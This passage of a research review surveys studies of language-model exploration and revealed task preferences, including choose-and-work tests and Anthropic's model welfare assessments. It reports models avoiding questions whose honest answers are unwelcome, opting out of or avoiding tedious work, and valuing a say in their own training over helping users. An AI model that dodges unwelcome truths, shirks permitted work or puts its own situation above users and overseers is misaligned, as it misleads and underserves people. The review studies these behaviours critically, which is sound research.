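Two further experiments suggest that obedience is not the only reason models repeat themselves. In the first, GPT-5.4 played the students' version in a web browser, with the same instructions. It tended to choose the same potion and ingredients whether or not they worked, and was right in only 27% of free trials. A model trying to fill flasks would have changed a failing recipe. But the researchers had told it to complete the task, so it may have been trying to get through the trials quickly.

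The second was a fishing game where the explicit goal was to score as many points as possible by filling nets. Each net holds one kind of animal, and switching to another kind empties it, though this is sometimes worth the loss. GPT-5 stayed with its choice longer than people did and filled fewer nets (36.7 compared with 38.6). Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those. Repetition lowered scores in this game, so some models seem to repeat earlier choices out of habit, much as the smallest Gemma 2 model copied the most frequent action in its prompt.

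GPT-5's repetition in the potion game is therefore weak evidence of indifference. Two more versions of the prompt would help, one stating that full flasks don't count for anything and one asking the player to learn every recipe. If GPT-5 tried more potions in the first version, it had probably been following an implied goal. If it did so only in the second, it can explore but has little tendency to do so unless asked.

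Gemini's result needs the same check, since it may have interpreted the game as a request to learn all the recipes. But GPT-5 had the same prompt and learned only one recipe, while Gemini learned six. The wording alone can't explain that difference, so models evidently respond differently to a vague instruction.

### When the only instruction is to explore

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye and colleagues gave agents no task beyond the goal of exploring three text-based worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) for up to 100 steps. The prompt called the agent "curious" and told it to "fully understand the environment through systematic exploration". This tests how thoroughly an agent explores when asked, not whether it would explore unasked. The difference matters because an instruction to investigate every file had already made agents more likely to open planted solutions.

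The score is checkpoint coverage, the share of a world's important features that the agent finds. Software lists these features from the game's data and checks the record of the run for each one, so no one has to judge whether the run looks exploratory.

Each agent then wrote notes on what it had found, and Qwen3-4B attempted tasks in the same worlds with those notes in its prompt. Without notes, it succeeded 23.4% of the time. All figures are averages over the three worlds.

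| Explorer | Steps used | Coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43 | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 31 | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Most of these agents stopped with much of their budget left, although they were instructed to explore fully. Using more steps didn't guarantee better coverage. Llama 3.1 took nearly twice as many steps as GPT-4.1 but found far less.

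Exploring first helped with the later task only when the model explored well. Ye and colleagues suggest that thin or repetitive notes distract the model using them. Where scores fell, the drops were small enough that they could be due to chance, since a success rate near 30% on the household world's 274 test cases has a standard error of almost three percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5's gain is more convincing, but part of it may come from clearer writing, because each explorer wrote its own notes. Having one model write the notes for every explorer would separate the effect of exploration from that of writing.

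Training on tasks alone reduced coverage in all three worlds. In one bedroom, a model trained this way looked around once and answered "done". The researchers also trained a version that alternated between tasks and exploration, with coverage as the reward for exploring. That version of Qwen3-4B completed 77.2% of tasks without exploring first and 79.5% after exploring, compared with 73.9% and 73.5% for the version trained only on tasks.

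These results suggest that a model may stay with the first thing that works because its training rewarded only finishing tasks. A model whose training rewarded coverage would probably explore even in a test with no goal. A tester who knew nothing about its training could mistake this for a drive the model had developed by itself.

### Left alone with a memory and an operator

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, came closer to setting no goal. He ran six models three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles. At the end of a cycle, the model wrote a private note to itself, which it received at the start of the next. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply. It could not search the web or run code.

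Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns:

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one project, o3 started with ant colonies, which find short routes by leaving scent trails. It designed an algorithm with "negative pheromones" that steer ants away from bad routes, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by tracing through the code without running it. Gemini 2.5 Pro incorrectly predicted its first action in the next cycle, then revised its experiment to predict only the type of action. Claude Opus 4.1 moved from the Ship of Theseus (a puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after every plank is replaced) to theories of consciousness.

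Three of the six models each followed one pattern in all their runs. If the patterns had been assigned to runs at random, in the same overall proportions, that many models would be this consistent only about 3% of the time, so the models probably do differ. But Szeider used temperatures of 0.2 or lower, which makes repeated runs of one model more alike, and all 18 runs used the same prompt.

That prompt contained several suggestions, even though it included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want". It described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that must "proactively choose what to explore", so a model that then explores is following the prompt. It also included the line "You exist in cycles", which makes the model's own nature an obvious subject.

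The choice of tools had the same effect. A model had nothing to search and could not run code, so it could learn something new only from the operator or by observing itself. The study is therefore better evidence of which topics models choose than of whether they seek information.

The operator's replies also shaped some runs. Claude Opus 4.1 turned to scientific theories after the operator questioned its link to Gödel's theorems, and it ended with thoughts on finite time after the operator mentioned being mortal. The two Claude models and Gemini sent between five and eight messages per run on average. GPT-5 and o3 always built projects; GPT-5 sent about two messages per run and o3 sent fewer than one. More conversation may have encouraged talk about the self, or models already inclined to such talk may have sent more messages as a result.

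No model asked for more abilities, complained about its limits or tried to keep running after the session. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and does not claim that the models are self-aware. Researchers have also collected free-time essays and tool sessions from 20 models, which allows a broader comparison of the topics that models choose. Researchers could test for exploration by repeating Szeider's study with a collection of unfamiliar documents and a second prompt that omits the words "explore" and "exist" and says that the model may stop at any time.

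## Measuring task preferences by making models choose and then work

What a model does with free time is weak evidence of what it prefers, because it doesn't show which alternatives the model would turn down. If a model writes about memory, for example, it hasn't necessarily rejected writing about ant colonies. A choice between two set tasks shows which one the model passed over. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered such choices to 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made each model work on the task it picked. Anthropic had already run similar tests on its own models, but these covered only a few features of the tasks.

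### From choices to scores

The prompt shows two tasks, A and B, in random order. The model writes A or B on the first line of its reply and then does that task, which makes the choice a revealed preference instead of a stated one. For long job tasks, the software cut the reply off after 300 tokens to save money, but the model had no information about this limit when it chose.

A plain count of wins would mix up what a model prefers with where each task happened to appear in the prompt. The researchers therefore fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise results into scores, and added a term for position:

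P(first option chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁ − β₂ + α))

Here β₁ and β₂ are the scores of the first and second options, and α is the position bias, which is positive if the model favours the first option. A program finds the scores and the α that best match the choices. A small penalty on large scores keeps an option that always wins from getting an infinite score.

The researchers then converted the scores to Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players, by multiplying β by 400 / ln 10, or about 174. If an option is d points ahead of another and position plays no part, the chance that the model picks it is

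P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 600 points gives odds of 10^1.5 to 1, or about 32 to 1, so the model picks that option 97% of the time. An option 310 points behind an otherwise equal one has odds of about 0.17 to 1, or a 14% chance of being picked. Only differences between scores are meaningful. A low score doesn't show that a model dislikes a task, since it may be happy to do both of the tasks on offer. A forced choice also can't show that the model would rather do neither.

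### When the order decides

Position bias was large in several models. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever job task came first by 964 points, so it would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks 99.6% of the time. If it preferred one task to another by 600 points, it would nearly always pick that task when it came first, but only 11% of the time when it came second. The task would win about 55% of the time over both orders, and a tester who looked only at wins would conclude that the model had almost no preference.

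The bias can also change direction with the type of option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option by 284 points when choosing between questions, but the first by 196 points when choosing between job tasks. Models that reasoned before answering had smaller biases, averaging about 100 points in either direction on job tasks, compared with 417 for models that didn't.

The α term corrects for position bias only if the bias is the same for every pair, which it may not be. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, paper or film. In the runs with position data, order decided the choice for a median of 40% of items. For Llama 3.1 70B, order decided 72% of the product choices when Llama had written the model-written description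 itself, but 26% when other models had written it. Showing every pair in both orders would reveal such differences, but would take twice as many trials.

### Tedious and creative tasks

To test whether models are averse to tedium, Wang and colleagues had them choose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long. Three tasks were tedious (converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Most pairs ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160. Each model made 150 choices per task, 900 in all.

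A model might choose the shorter version simply because it is less work, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks at the same output length. For each task, they fitted a curve relating the chance of choosing the shorter version to its length in tokens, including any written reasoning. They then averaged each curve over the model's typical output lengths. If a model chose the shorter version 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 50% for creative ones, the difference, called the tedium gap, would be 0.3.

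The gap tended to grow with a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned before answering and 0.58 among the nine that did not, though the second correlation could be due to chance. More capable reasoning models chose both the shorter tedious task and the longer creative task more often, so a general preference for using fewer tokens can't explain their behaviour.

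However, the two kinds of task differ in ways other than tedium. Only the temperature conversions have right and wrong answers, and a longer list leaves more room for error. If a model gets each conversion right 99% of the time, it has a 45% chance of a perfect list of 80 but only a 20% chance of a perfect list of 160. Sorting also gets harder as the list grows, and models were told not to show their working. A model whose training rewarded correct answers could therefore prefer short lists because it is more likely to get them right.

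*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. The study also had models choose a task and then do it, using five older ones such as GPT-4o. The models strongly avoided a task when a note described it as probably too difficult and the effort as pointless. The note gave two reasons to avoid the task, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. A cleaner test of tedium would use dull work that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out the same word over and over.

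### Preferences between questions

For the second experiment, the researchers started with 537,360 questions from Quora. They used a model to label 40,000 of them and remove unsuitable ones. They then picked 180 by hand, 20 for each of nine types, such as explaining a concept, troubleshooting and relationship advice. They added 20 questions of a tenth type, called "leisure". Each model made 900 choices, always between questions of different types.

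To produce the leisure questions, the tested models first wrote essays about anything they wanted. Llama 3.3 70B then read an essay and wrote a question that might have prompted it, in the casual style of a Quora user. For example, an essay on fungi led to a question about what made fungi so special.

Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best, often by hundreds of points. Concept explanations and troubleshooting came next. All 20 models gave strongly negative scores to requests for recommendations and for ethical judgments. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite types was usually more than 600 points. The models ranked the types similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models, but rank correlation doesn't measure how strong the preferences are. In a smaller test with twelve tasks, *do llms have stable preferences* found that GPT-5 mini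 and Claude Haiku 4.5 liked and disliked the same tasks, but sometimes to very different degrees.

The label "leisure" refers only to where the questions came from, and the fungi question could just as well count as a concept explanation. A simpler possible explanation for the questions' popularity is that their answers come readily. When a model can write anything, it writes text that it is already very likely to produce, and these questions were designed to bring out that text. Choosing them for that reason would still be a preference in the behavioural sense, but it would not show that the model wants time off from people's requests.

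Another difference is that models wrote all 20 leisure questions and people wrote the other 180, and models tend to favour model-written text. In the data that Żatuchin re-analysed, five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so only 36% of the time. Any extra preference the models had for their own text was about two percentage points, which could be chance. A shared preference for model-written text would explain why models like questions based on one another's essays.

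Neither explanation is certain. Żatuchin's data concern descriptions, and Wang and colleagues deliberately made their questions sound human. Familiar wording also doesn't explain every such preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that were about equally predictable to the model judging them. Among the most predictable answers, judges favoured their own on a coding benchmark, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 would mean no favouritism), but hardly at all on a health benchmark (1.03). A tester could separate the explanations by having a model write questions of all ten types and measuring how probable each answer is before fitting the scores.

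The models' preference for explaining concepts does not by itself indicate curiosity, because a model can usually explain a concept from what it already knows.

### Questions with unwelcome answers

Wang and colleagues also studied which features of a question attract or put off models. They had all 20 models label 514 questions, 494 of them from Quora, on 15 features. One feature, "uncomfortable truth", was how likely the asker was to find an honest answer unwelcome. They then used each model's own labels to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held constant. The last column of the table converts the effect into the chance that a model picks the question over an otherwise identical one with the lowest level of that feature.

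| Feature of the question | Elo effect | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer causes harm | −120 | 33% |
| Honest answer likely to be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Explicitly obscene | −463 | 7% |

Models also preferred well-written questions and askers who sounded distressed. The preference for distressed askers suggests that models weren't simply avoiding emotional subjects in the third row.

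The researchers call the avoidance of unwelcome answers "covert sycophancy". Sycophancy usually means flattering people or agreeing with them, but they argue that here a model avoids the bad news by answering something else. The design allowed this, since the model had to leave one question unanswered in every trial and no one had asked for that answer in particular. In an ordinary chat, the model can't swap the question for an easier one, so the finding is more relevant to an agent that chooses which of many requests to deal with first.

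The labels are also a weak point, because the models agreed only moderately on uncomfortable truth (0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and less on how helpful an answer could be (0.42). Each model both labelled the questions and chose between them, so it might have called a question uncomfortable for the same reason that it avoided it. But the overall pattern was the same when using the label that most models gave, so this can't fully explain it.

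A more direct test would keep the question the same and change the facts. For example, someone could ask whether a business plan is sound, with a good plan attached in one version of the task and a hopeless one in the other. If the model avoids only the version with the hopeless plan, it is probably because it would have to give an unwelcome answer.

### Preferences between jobs

The third experiment used GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers took 20 tasks from each of nine industry sectors, and each model made 720 choices between tasks from different sectors. Professional, scientific and technical services scored highest. Real estate, retail, and finance and insurance had negative scores, while manufacturing and health care were close to zero.

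Models agreed less about jobs than about questions, with a median rank correlation of 0.53 between pairs of models. Models of similar strength tended to agree with each other.

The reason for these preferences is unclear, because a real estate task differs from a software task in length, format and difficulty for the model, as well as in subject. The models were also told that some tasks came with reference files, which they would receive when they did the work, and were then asked to begin at once. If tasks in some sectors depend more on these files, a model might avoid those sectors because it doesn't have the files. A better test of whether the sector matters would be to rewrite the same task for different industries, such as a budget for an estate agent and one for a laboratory.

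### More capable models are more consistent

Preferences are inconsistent if a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Wang and colleagues measured how often three options formed such a cycle. They measured the strength of preferences as the average distance of the fitted probabilities from 50%. On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (correlation −0.67) and stronger preferences (correlation 0.51). Mazeika and colleagues had already found the same trends in stated preferences.

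Part of the first trend comes from position bias. If the order of the options is random, a model that always picks the first one is choosing between tasks at random, and random choices put a quarter of all triplets in a cycle. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that had a bias of at least 200 points. The correlation for questions weakened only slightly, to −0.60, but for jobs it dropped to −0.25, which could easily be chance. The researchers consider the full results more representative, since a choice that depends on the order is inconsistent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but the filtered results are better for testing whether stronger models have clearer preferences. They support that claim for questions and are inconclusive for jobs.

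The strength measure already leaves out position bias, so this problem doesn't affect it. But it gives each option a single score, which can hide a mixture of preferences. Suppose a model favours A by 400 points half the time and B by 400 points the other half. Overall, it picks each option half the time, as if it were indifferent.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found signs of such mixtures in seven open models. They asked the models which of two jokes was funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit, along with two kinds of factual question. In the moral dilemmas, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

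A single ranking with random noise could not explain the inconsistencies, even when the wording and order stayed the same. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted new choices better. Repeating one pair many times won't reveal a mixture, because random noise can produce the same 50% split, so the tester has to look for patterns across many pairs.

### Free time with and without tools

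Wang and colleagues also gave the models two versions of free time. In the first, each model wrote 20 essays on any topic and in any style. Llama 3.3 70B labelled the tone of 336 of the 400 essays (84%) as "contemplative". The next most common labels were "whimsical" (19 essays) and "lyrical" (17). The topics varied more than the tone. Memory, the most common, was the theme of only 38 essays, followed by attention with 28. Since one model assigned all the labels and "contemplative" is a broad word, the 84% may exaggerate how alike the essays were.

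In the second version, each model had 20 sessions on a fresh computer, with a command line, web search, a tool for opening web pages and a way to end the session early. The prompt said "You have some free time" and told the model to do whatever it liked, for up to ten turns.

When given tools, the models did different things. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, such as the Mandelbrot set, or run Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3, often got confused by the tools and stopped early.

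The free sessions are the part of the study most relevant to curiosity, because a model had no task to complete and could use web search to learn something new. Unlike the prompt in Szeider's study, the prompt for these sessions did not describe the model as an explorer. The choices between tedious tasks, unwelcome questions and job sectors are about what a model would rather produce, and neither option gives it anything to find out.

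More capable models covered more topics per session (a correlation of 0.56), but they also used more turns (0.66). Models that have trouble using their tools have fewer turns in which to change the subject, so the difference in topics may not reflect wider interests. Comparing topics per successful action would remove much of this advantage.

The stronger models tended to draw mathematical pictures, while the weaker ones did more open-ended web research. Drawing the Mandelbrot set from a formula the model already knows is closer to making something than to finding something out, though a model could also use such a program to explore. The results therefore don't show that curiosity increases with capability. A better measure of curiosity would be how often a model looks up something it doesn't know and then follows up on what it finds.

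### Did training produce these preferences?

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences "emergent", meaning that the aims of training don't easily explain them. Companies want models that do tedious work, since customers will pay for it. Developers reward models for helping people, not for writing about stillness, and don't seem to have trained them to dislike real estate.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone intended the preferences, but training can also have unintended effects. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) shows this with brands. Models usually say Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. Across 102 models, the brand recommended most often differed from the brand named most often in 26 of 42 product categories.

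To find out where this came from, Parikh used three open models whose developers had released a version after each stage of training. The main shift came at direct preference optimization, a stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. The chance of picking the recommended brand over the commonly named one rose by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points in the three models. Yet in 260,000 of the training pairs for one of them, the recommended brands appeared in only three of the better answers and one of the worse ones. Training had changed the models' brand preferences with almost no mention of those brands, and a dislike of real estate could arise in a similarly indirect way.

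The similar tone of the free essays may also come from pretraining, through habits the models had before they became assistants. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave a pretrained model about a thousand examples of how to answer requests. These included some metaphors, but none about time. The model then tended to describe time as a river. Even after they added an example that compared time to a sandwich, it still used a river in 48% of its answers. It took five to seven copies of the unusual metaphor to change this.

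An aversion to tedium could have the same origin, because people often write about avoiding dull chores. Wang and colleagues argue that this aversion conflicts with the role of a helpful assistant, but a model can learn that role and still keep habits from human writing.

Comparing models before and after each stage of training would help to settle whether the training that follows pretraining created their task preferences. Wang and colleagues could not do this because they had no access to the pretrained versions. Parikh's method would work for tasks too. A pretrained model may not follow an instruction to choose, but a tester can list two tasks in both orders, begin the reply with "I'd pick" and measure the probability of each continuation.

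Further training can also change task preferences even when the training data doesn't mention the tasks. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about why people use AI, then tested them with the choose-and-work test from Wang and colleagues. The original model preferred tasks that helped the user over tasks that helped someone else, with a score of 1.57. The score was 0.15 for a copy trained on documents that described users as exploitative. The pattern was less clear in a second model, OLMo.

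A prompt can change preferences without any training. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between tasks as its usual assistant character and as other characters. An "evil" character's preferences were slightly negatively correlated with the assistant's (−0.15). The researchers also found a pattern in the model's internal activity that predicted its choices. Strengthening this pattern for one task and weakening it for the other could move the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%. The same pattern influenced the choices of every character they tested. Similar steering did not work on a larger Qwen model.

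The scores Wang and colleagues report therefore describe how each model chooses in its default role, and it may choose differently in another. Before attributing a preference to a model in general, a tester should repeat the test with different system prompts (the standing instructions that set a model's role) and report which preferences stay the same.

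## Task choices and opt-outs in model welfare assessments

Anthropic tests the task preferences of its Claude models for a different reason, to assess the models' welfare. It publishes a system card for each new model, a document on how it tested the model, and since May 2025 some of these cards have included a model welfare assessment. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, models now plan, reason and interact in ways that raise the question of whether they have experiences. Anthropic is deeply uncertain about the answer but thinks it possible that they do. If a model has interests, its welfare may depend partly on whether it gets what it prefers.

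Models' preferences also matter for safety. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it would be worrying if a model had self-interested preferences that overrode the values its training was meant to give it.

The assessments combine interviews, choices between tasks, and signs of emotion in what a model writes. Anthropic doesn't claim that these methods measure welfare reliably. It trained Opus 4 to be helpful, not to report accurately on its internal states, and it accepts that a model could seem cheerful while faring badly, or the other way round.

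### Comparing tasks with doing nothing

Anthropic tested Opus 4's preferences with artificial tasks that varied in difficulty (easy, medium or hard), expected impact (positive, neutral or negative), topic and type, such as recalling facts or creative writing. The set also included "free choice" tasks, such as "Do anything you like", and "opt out" tasks, such as "Do nothing". The model saw two tasks at a time and was told to complete the one it preferred. Each task gained or lost Elo points over 75 rounds of comparisons, and the average rating of the opt-out tasks served as a neutral baseline. The model would usually choose to do nothing over a task rated below this baseline, a preference that forced choices without opt-out tasks can't show.

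Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% fell below the baseline, compared with 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact. Anthropic concluded that most real use matches the model's preferences because harmful requests are rare. Opus 4 also preferred free choice over assigned tasks and slightly preferred easier tasks. It had no consistent preference for any topic or type of task.

The result for harmful tasks is hard to interpret because Anthropic trains its models to refuse such requests. Choosing "Do nothing" over planning an attack on a nuclear power plant is nearly the same as refusing to plan it, so harmlessness training alone would predict this result. One reply is that people also learn their aversion to cruelty, and no one concludes that it isn't really theirs. That is a fair point about behaviour, since a trained preference still predicts what a model will do. But whether the preference matters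 for the model's welfare depends on whether the model has interests at all.

The baseline may also be too low. Training rewards an assistant for answering, and "Do nothing" requires almost no answer, so a model might rank most ordinary tasks above it just out of a habit of answering. The high ratings of ordinary tasks are therefore better evidence that Opus 4 prefers answering to stopping than that it likes its work. A second baseline, such as copying out a list of words, would show how strongly the model prefers ordinary tasks to one that is merely harmless.

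### A larger set of tasks

The test of Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, used 3,600 tasks. Of these, 3,170 were based on what people ask Claude to do, such as coding, analysis and creative work. The other 430 covered unusual cases, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model explore a topic of its choice.

The tasks went through 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, which usually pairs competitors with similar scores. If each task appears once per round, this takes 90,000 choices, while comparing every possible pair would take about 6.5 million. A language model also scored each task on seven features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty and agency (roughly, how much freedom the task gives the model doing it).

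Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the best predictors of a task's rating. Mythos Preview's ratings correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested. Its ratings were also the only ones with a statistically significant positive correlation with agency, but with 3,600 tasks even a correlation of about 0.03 would be significant.

The table summarises the types of task that were common among each model's 20 highest-rated ones.

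| Model | Common among the highest-rated tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Serious ethical dilemmas, debugging, mathematical proofs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Serious ethical dilemmas, urgent debugging, creative work such as poems |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Practical help when much is at stake, invented worlds, expert explanations |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Ethical and personal dilemmas, introspection, invented worlds and languages |

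One of Mythos Preview's favourite tasks was helping a worried owner understand their dog's abnormal blood test before calling the vet. Another was describing the closest thing it has to having a word on the tip of the tongue. The lowest-rated tasks were similar for all four models and mostly involved revenge, harassment, sabotage or hacking. In one, a car dealer's employee wanted to wreck a customer's car and make it look like a mechanical failure.

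Mythos Preview's preference for inventing languages seems to come from the complexity and novelty of the task. When Anthropic varied the task, the preference was just as strong for inventing music, mathematics or ecosystems, but much weaker for a language task reduced to a simple word list.

The model also passed over practical tasks that it considered useful. Given a choice between designing a low-cost water filter and an artwork about how an animal senses the world, it chose the artwork, calling it "genuinely captivating" and the filter "more useful". Both ideas had been among Opus 4's highest-rated tasks a year earlier.

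### How stable the ranking is

Anthropic repeated the test of Mythos Preview with different prompts. One was more casual and did not require the model to do the task. Another described a shared queue in which other agents would do the remaining tasks. Three more asked the model to do whichever task seemed most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful. Apart from the "most helpful" version, the rankings had correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 with one another. The ranking by helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.48 with the ranking by preference, and Anthropic concluded that the model's preferences differ from its judgments of what is most helpful.

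Harmful tasks can make such rankings look more alike than they are. If a tenth of the tasks were harmful and scored three standard deviations below the rest in both rankings, the correlation would be about 0.45 even with no correlation among the harmless tasks. Excluding the harmful tasks would give a better measure of agreement.

In an outside assessment of Mythos Preview, Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, held 259 interviews with two unfinished versions of the model and ran automated tests. The model was largely consistent in reporting which tasks it preferred, but among harmless tasks, its reports only weakly predicted which ones it chose. It tended to report a preference for creative and complex tasks without choosing them over concrete and simple ones.

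This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the model likes difficult tasks. Eleos may have reached a different result because it tested earlier versions of the model or used other tasks. Harmful requests could also explain the difference. Some might be easier than the average task, such as a question about which complaints an HR department must investigate. If harmful requests are generally easier, then the model's avoidance of harm would account for part of its apparent preference for difficulty. How much Mythos Preview likes difficult tasks will remain uncertain until someone measures the correlation between difficulty and preference among harmless tasks alone.

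Anthropic also compared the ratings with activity inside four models. It used probes, which are simple formulas that detect patterns of activity linked to emotion words. It had built them from stories about characters who felt those emotions. Higher ratings correlated with intense (high-arousal) emotions, at 0.35 to 0.43. The correlation with pleasant emotions ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. For Mythos Preview, "awestruck" had the highest correlation (0.50) and "indifferent" the lowest (−0.61), while for Opus 4.6 "enraged" was among the highest.

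These results suggest that the preferred tasks are more intense but not necessarily more pleasant. However, the probes respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user, so they may reflect what the task is about rather than how the model responds to being given it. For example, a request from someone deciding whether to expose fraud in a drug trial is emotionally charged whatever the model's attitude to it.

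### Trading helpfulness for welfare measures

The Mythos Preview assessment also looked at how much the model values changes to its own situation. In interviews, the model had suggested measures such as having a say in its training. Anthropic then asked it to choose between one of these measures and a situation in which Claude was helpful or avoided harm, such as saving a user several hours of work or refusing to write an insulting message. Unlike the choices between tasks, this tested stated preferences, because both options were only described.

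The table shows how often three models chose the welfare measure over a minor act of helpfulness, depending on how Anthropic put the question.

| Model | Neutral question | Question from Anthropic's welfare team | Note that training may make models undervalue their welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

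(In one passage, Anthropic gives Mythos Preview's last two figures the other way round. The order shown here matches its main result and the pattern in the other two models.)

Under the welfare-team wording, Mythos Preview chose the welfare measure over avoiding a minor harm only 12% of the time. The other models did so between 8% and 20% of the time. Anthropic notes that it trained Mythos Preview to be helpful and harmless but did not directly train it to want these measures. The result suggests that the model's concern for its own situation can outweigh a small benefit to a user but rarely outweighs even a small harm.

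Mentioning the welfare team raised Mythos Preview's preference for welfare measures by 24 percentage points. Its answers were otherwise consistent, differing from the majority answer only 8% of the time over 30 versions of a question with different phrasings and orders. The models stayed in the same order under every wording, so the test is more useful for comparing models than for measuring how much weight any one model gives its welfare.

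The options also differ in scale. A change in how Anthropic treats a model could affect every copy of it, while the minor act of helpfulness saves one person a few hours. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that such trade-offs mostly measure how sensitive a model is to scale and how willing it is to express obviously correct preferences. A fairer comparison would match the scale, for example by weighing a small change in one conversation against a small benefit to one user.

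### Results for later models

Anthropic has not used the same tests in every system card. The welfare section of its February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 included no tests in which the model chose between two tasks. It relied on interviews, scores from simulated conversations and a review of training records. The review found that the model sometimes avoided tedious work, such as counting many items by hand, which fits the aversion to tedium that Wang and colleagues measured.

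Anthropic hopes to reduce this aversion because people often use Claude for such work. But if it does so through training, later tests will be harder to interpret, because a model that no longer avoids counting may mind it less, or may have learned to do it despite minding it as much as before.

Paired choices had returned by the time of the Mythos Preview assessment, and later assessments also used them. The table compares four models, and its entries for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 come from Mowshowitz's reports.

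| Model | Difficulty | Freedom to choose | Examples of preferred tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Slight preference for easier tasks | Preferred free choice | Poems, monologues, imaginary creatures |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Preferred harder tasks | Preferred more freedom | Dilemmas, introspection, invented languages |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | Preferred harder tasks | No such preference | Hard debugging, urgent work, introspection |
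| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Preferred easier tasks | Preferred well-defined work | Debugging, mathematics |

In the Mythos Preview assessment, more capable models had appeared to have a stronger preference for difficult tasks. Opus 4.8 broke that pattern. It came out only about six weeks after Opus 4.7, and Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.8 Part 2* (2026) describes it as slightly better overall, but the two models had opposite preferences about difficulty. Mowshowitz compares Opus 4.8 to bright students who learn to avoid any task at which they might fail. A preference that can reverse between two such similar models is more likely to come from details of their training than from general capability.

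Opus 5, released in July, liked tasks that gave it freedom over the outcome, but also tasks with tight constraints. In the results that Mowshowitz quotes, it rated the task of writing a puzzle whose answer is the puzzle itself much higher than earlier models did. Its dislikes were less distinctive. For each of the other models tested, at least 40 of the 50 tasks that Opus 5 avoided most were in that model's lowest-rated tenth, compared with five expected by chance. Claude models therefore agree much more about which tasks to avoid than about which to choose, as one would expect if their shared harmlessness training accounts for most of the avoidance.

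The trade-offs have also changed from model to model. Opus 4.7 and then Opus 4.8 were each slightly more willing than earlier models to choose welfare measures over helpfulness. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, however, reports that Mythos 5.1 made that choice less often than most earlier models. The measures it favoured most often would give it information, for example about harmful mistakes it had made. Anthropic judged its welfare to be broadly similar to that of Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

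Anthropic's assessments cover only its own models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that no other leading developer takes the problem seriously enough to attempt anything similar. For models from other companies, the closest evidence is the choose-and-work test by Wang and colleagues, which covered ten providers but was not designed to assess welfare.

### Giving the approved answer

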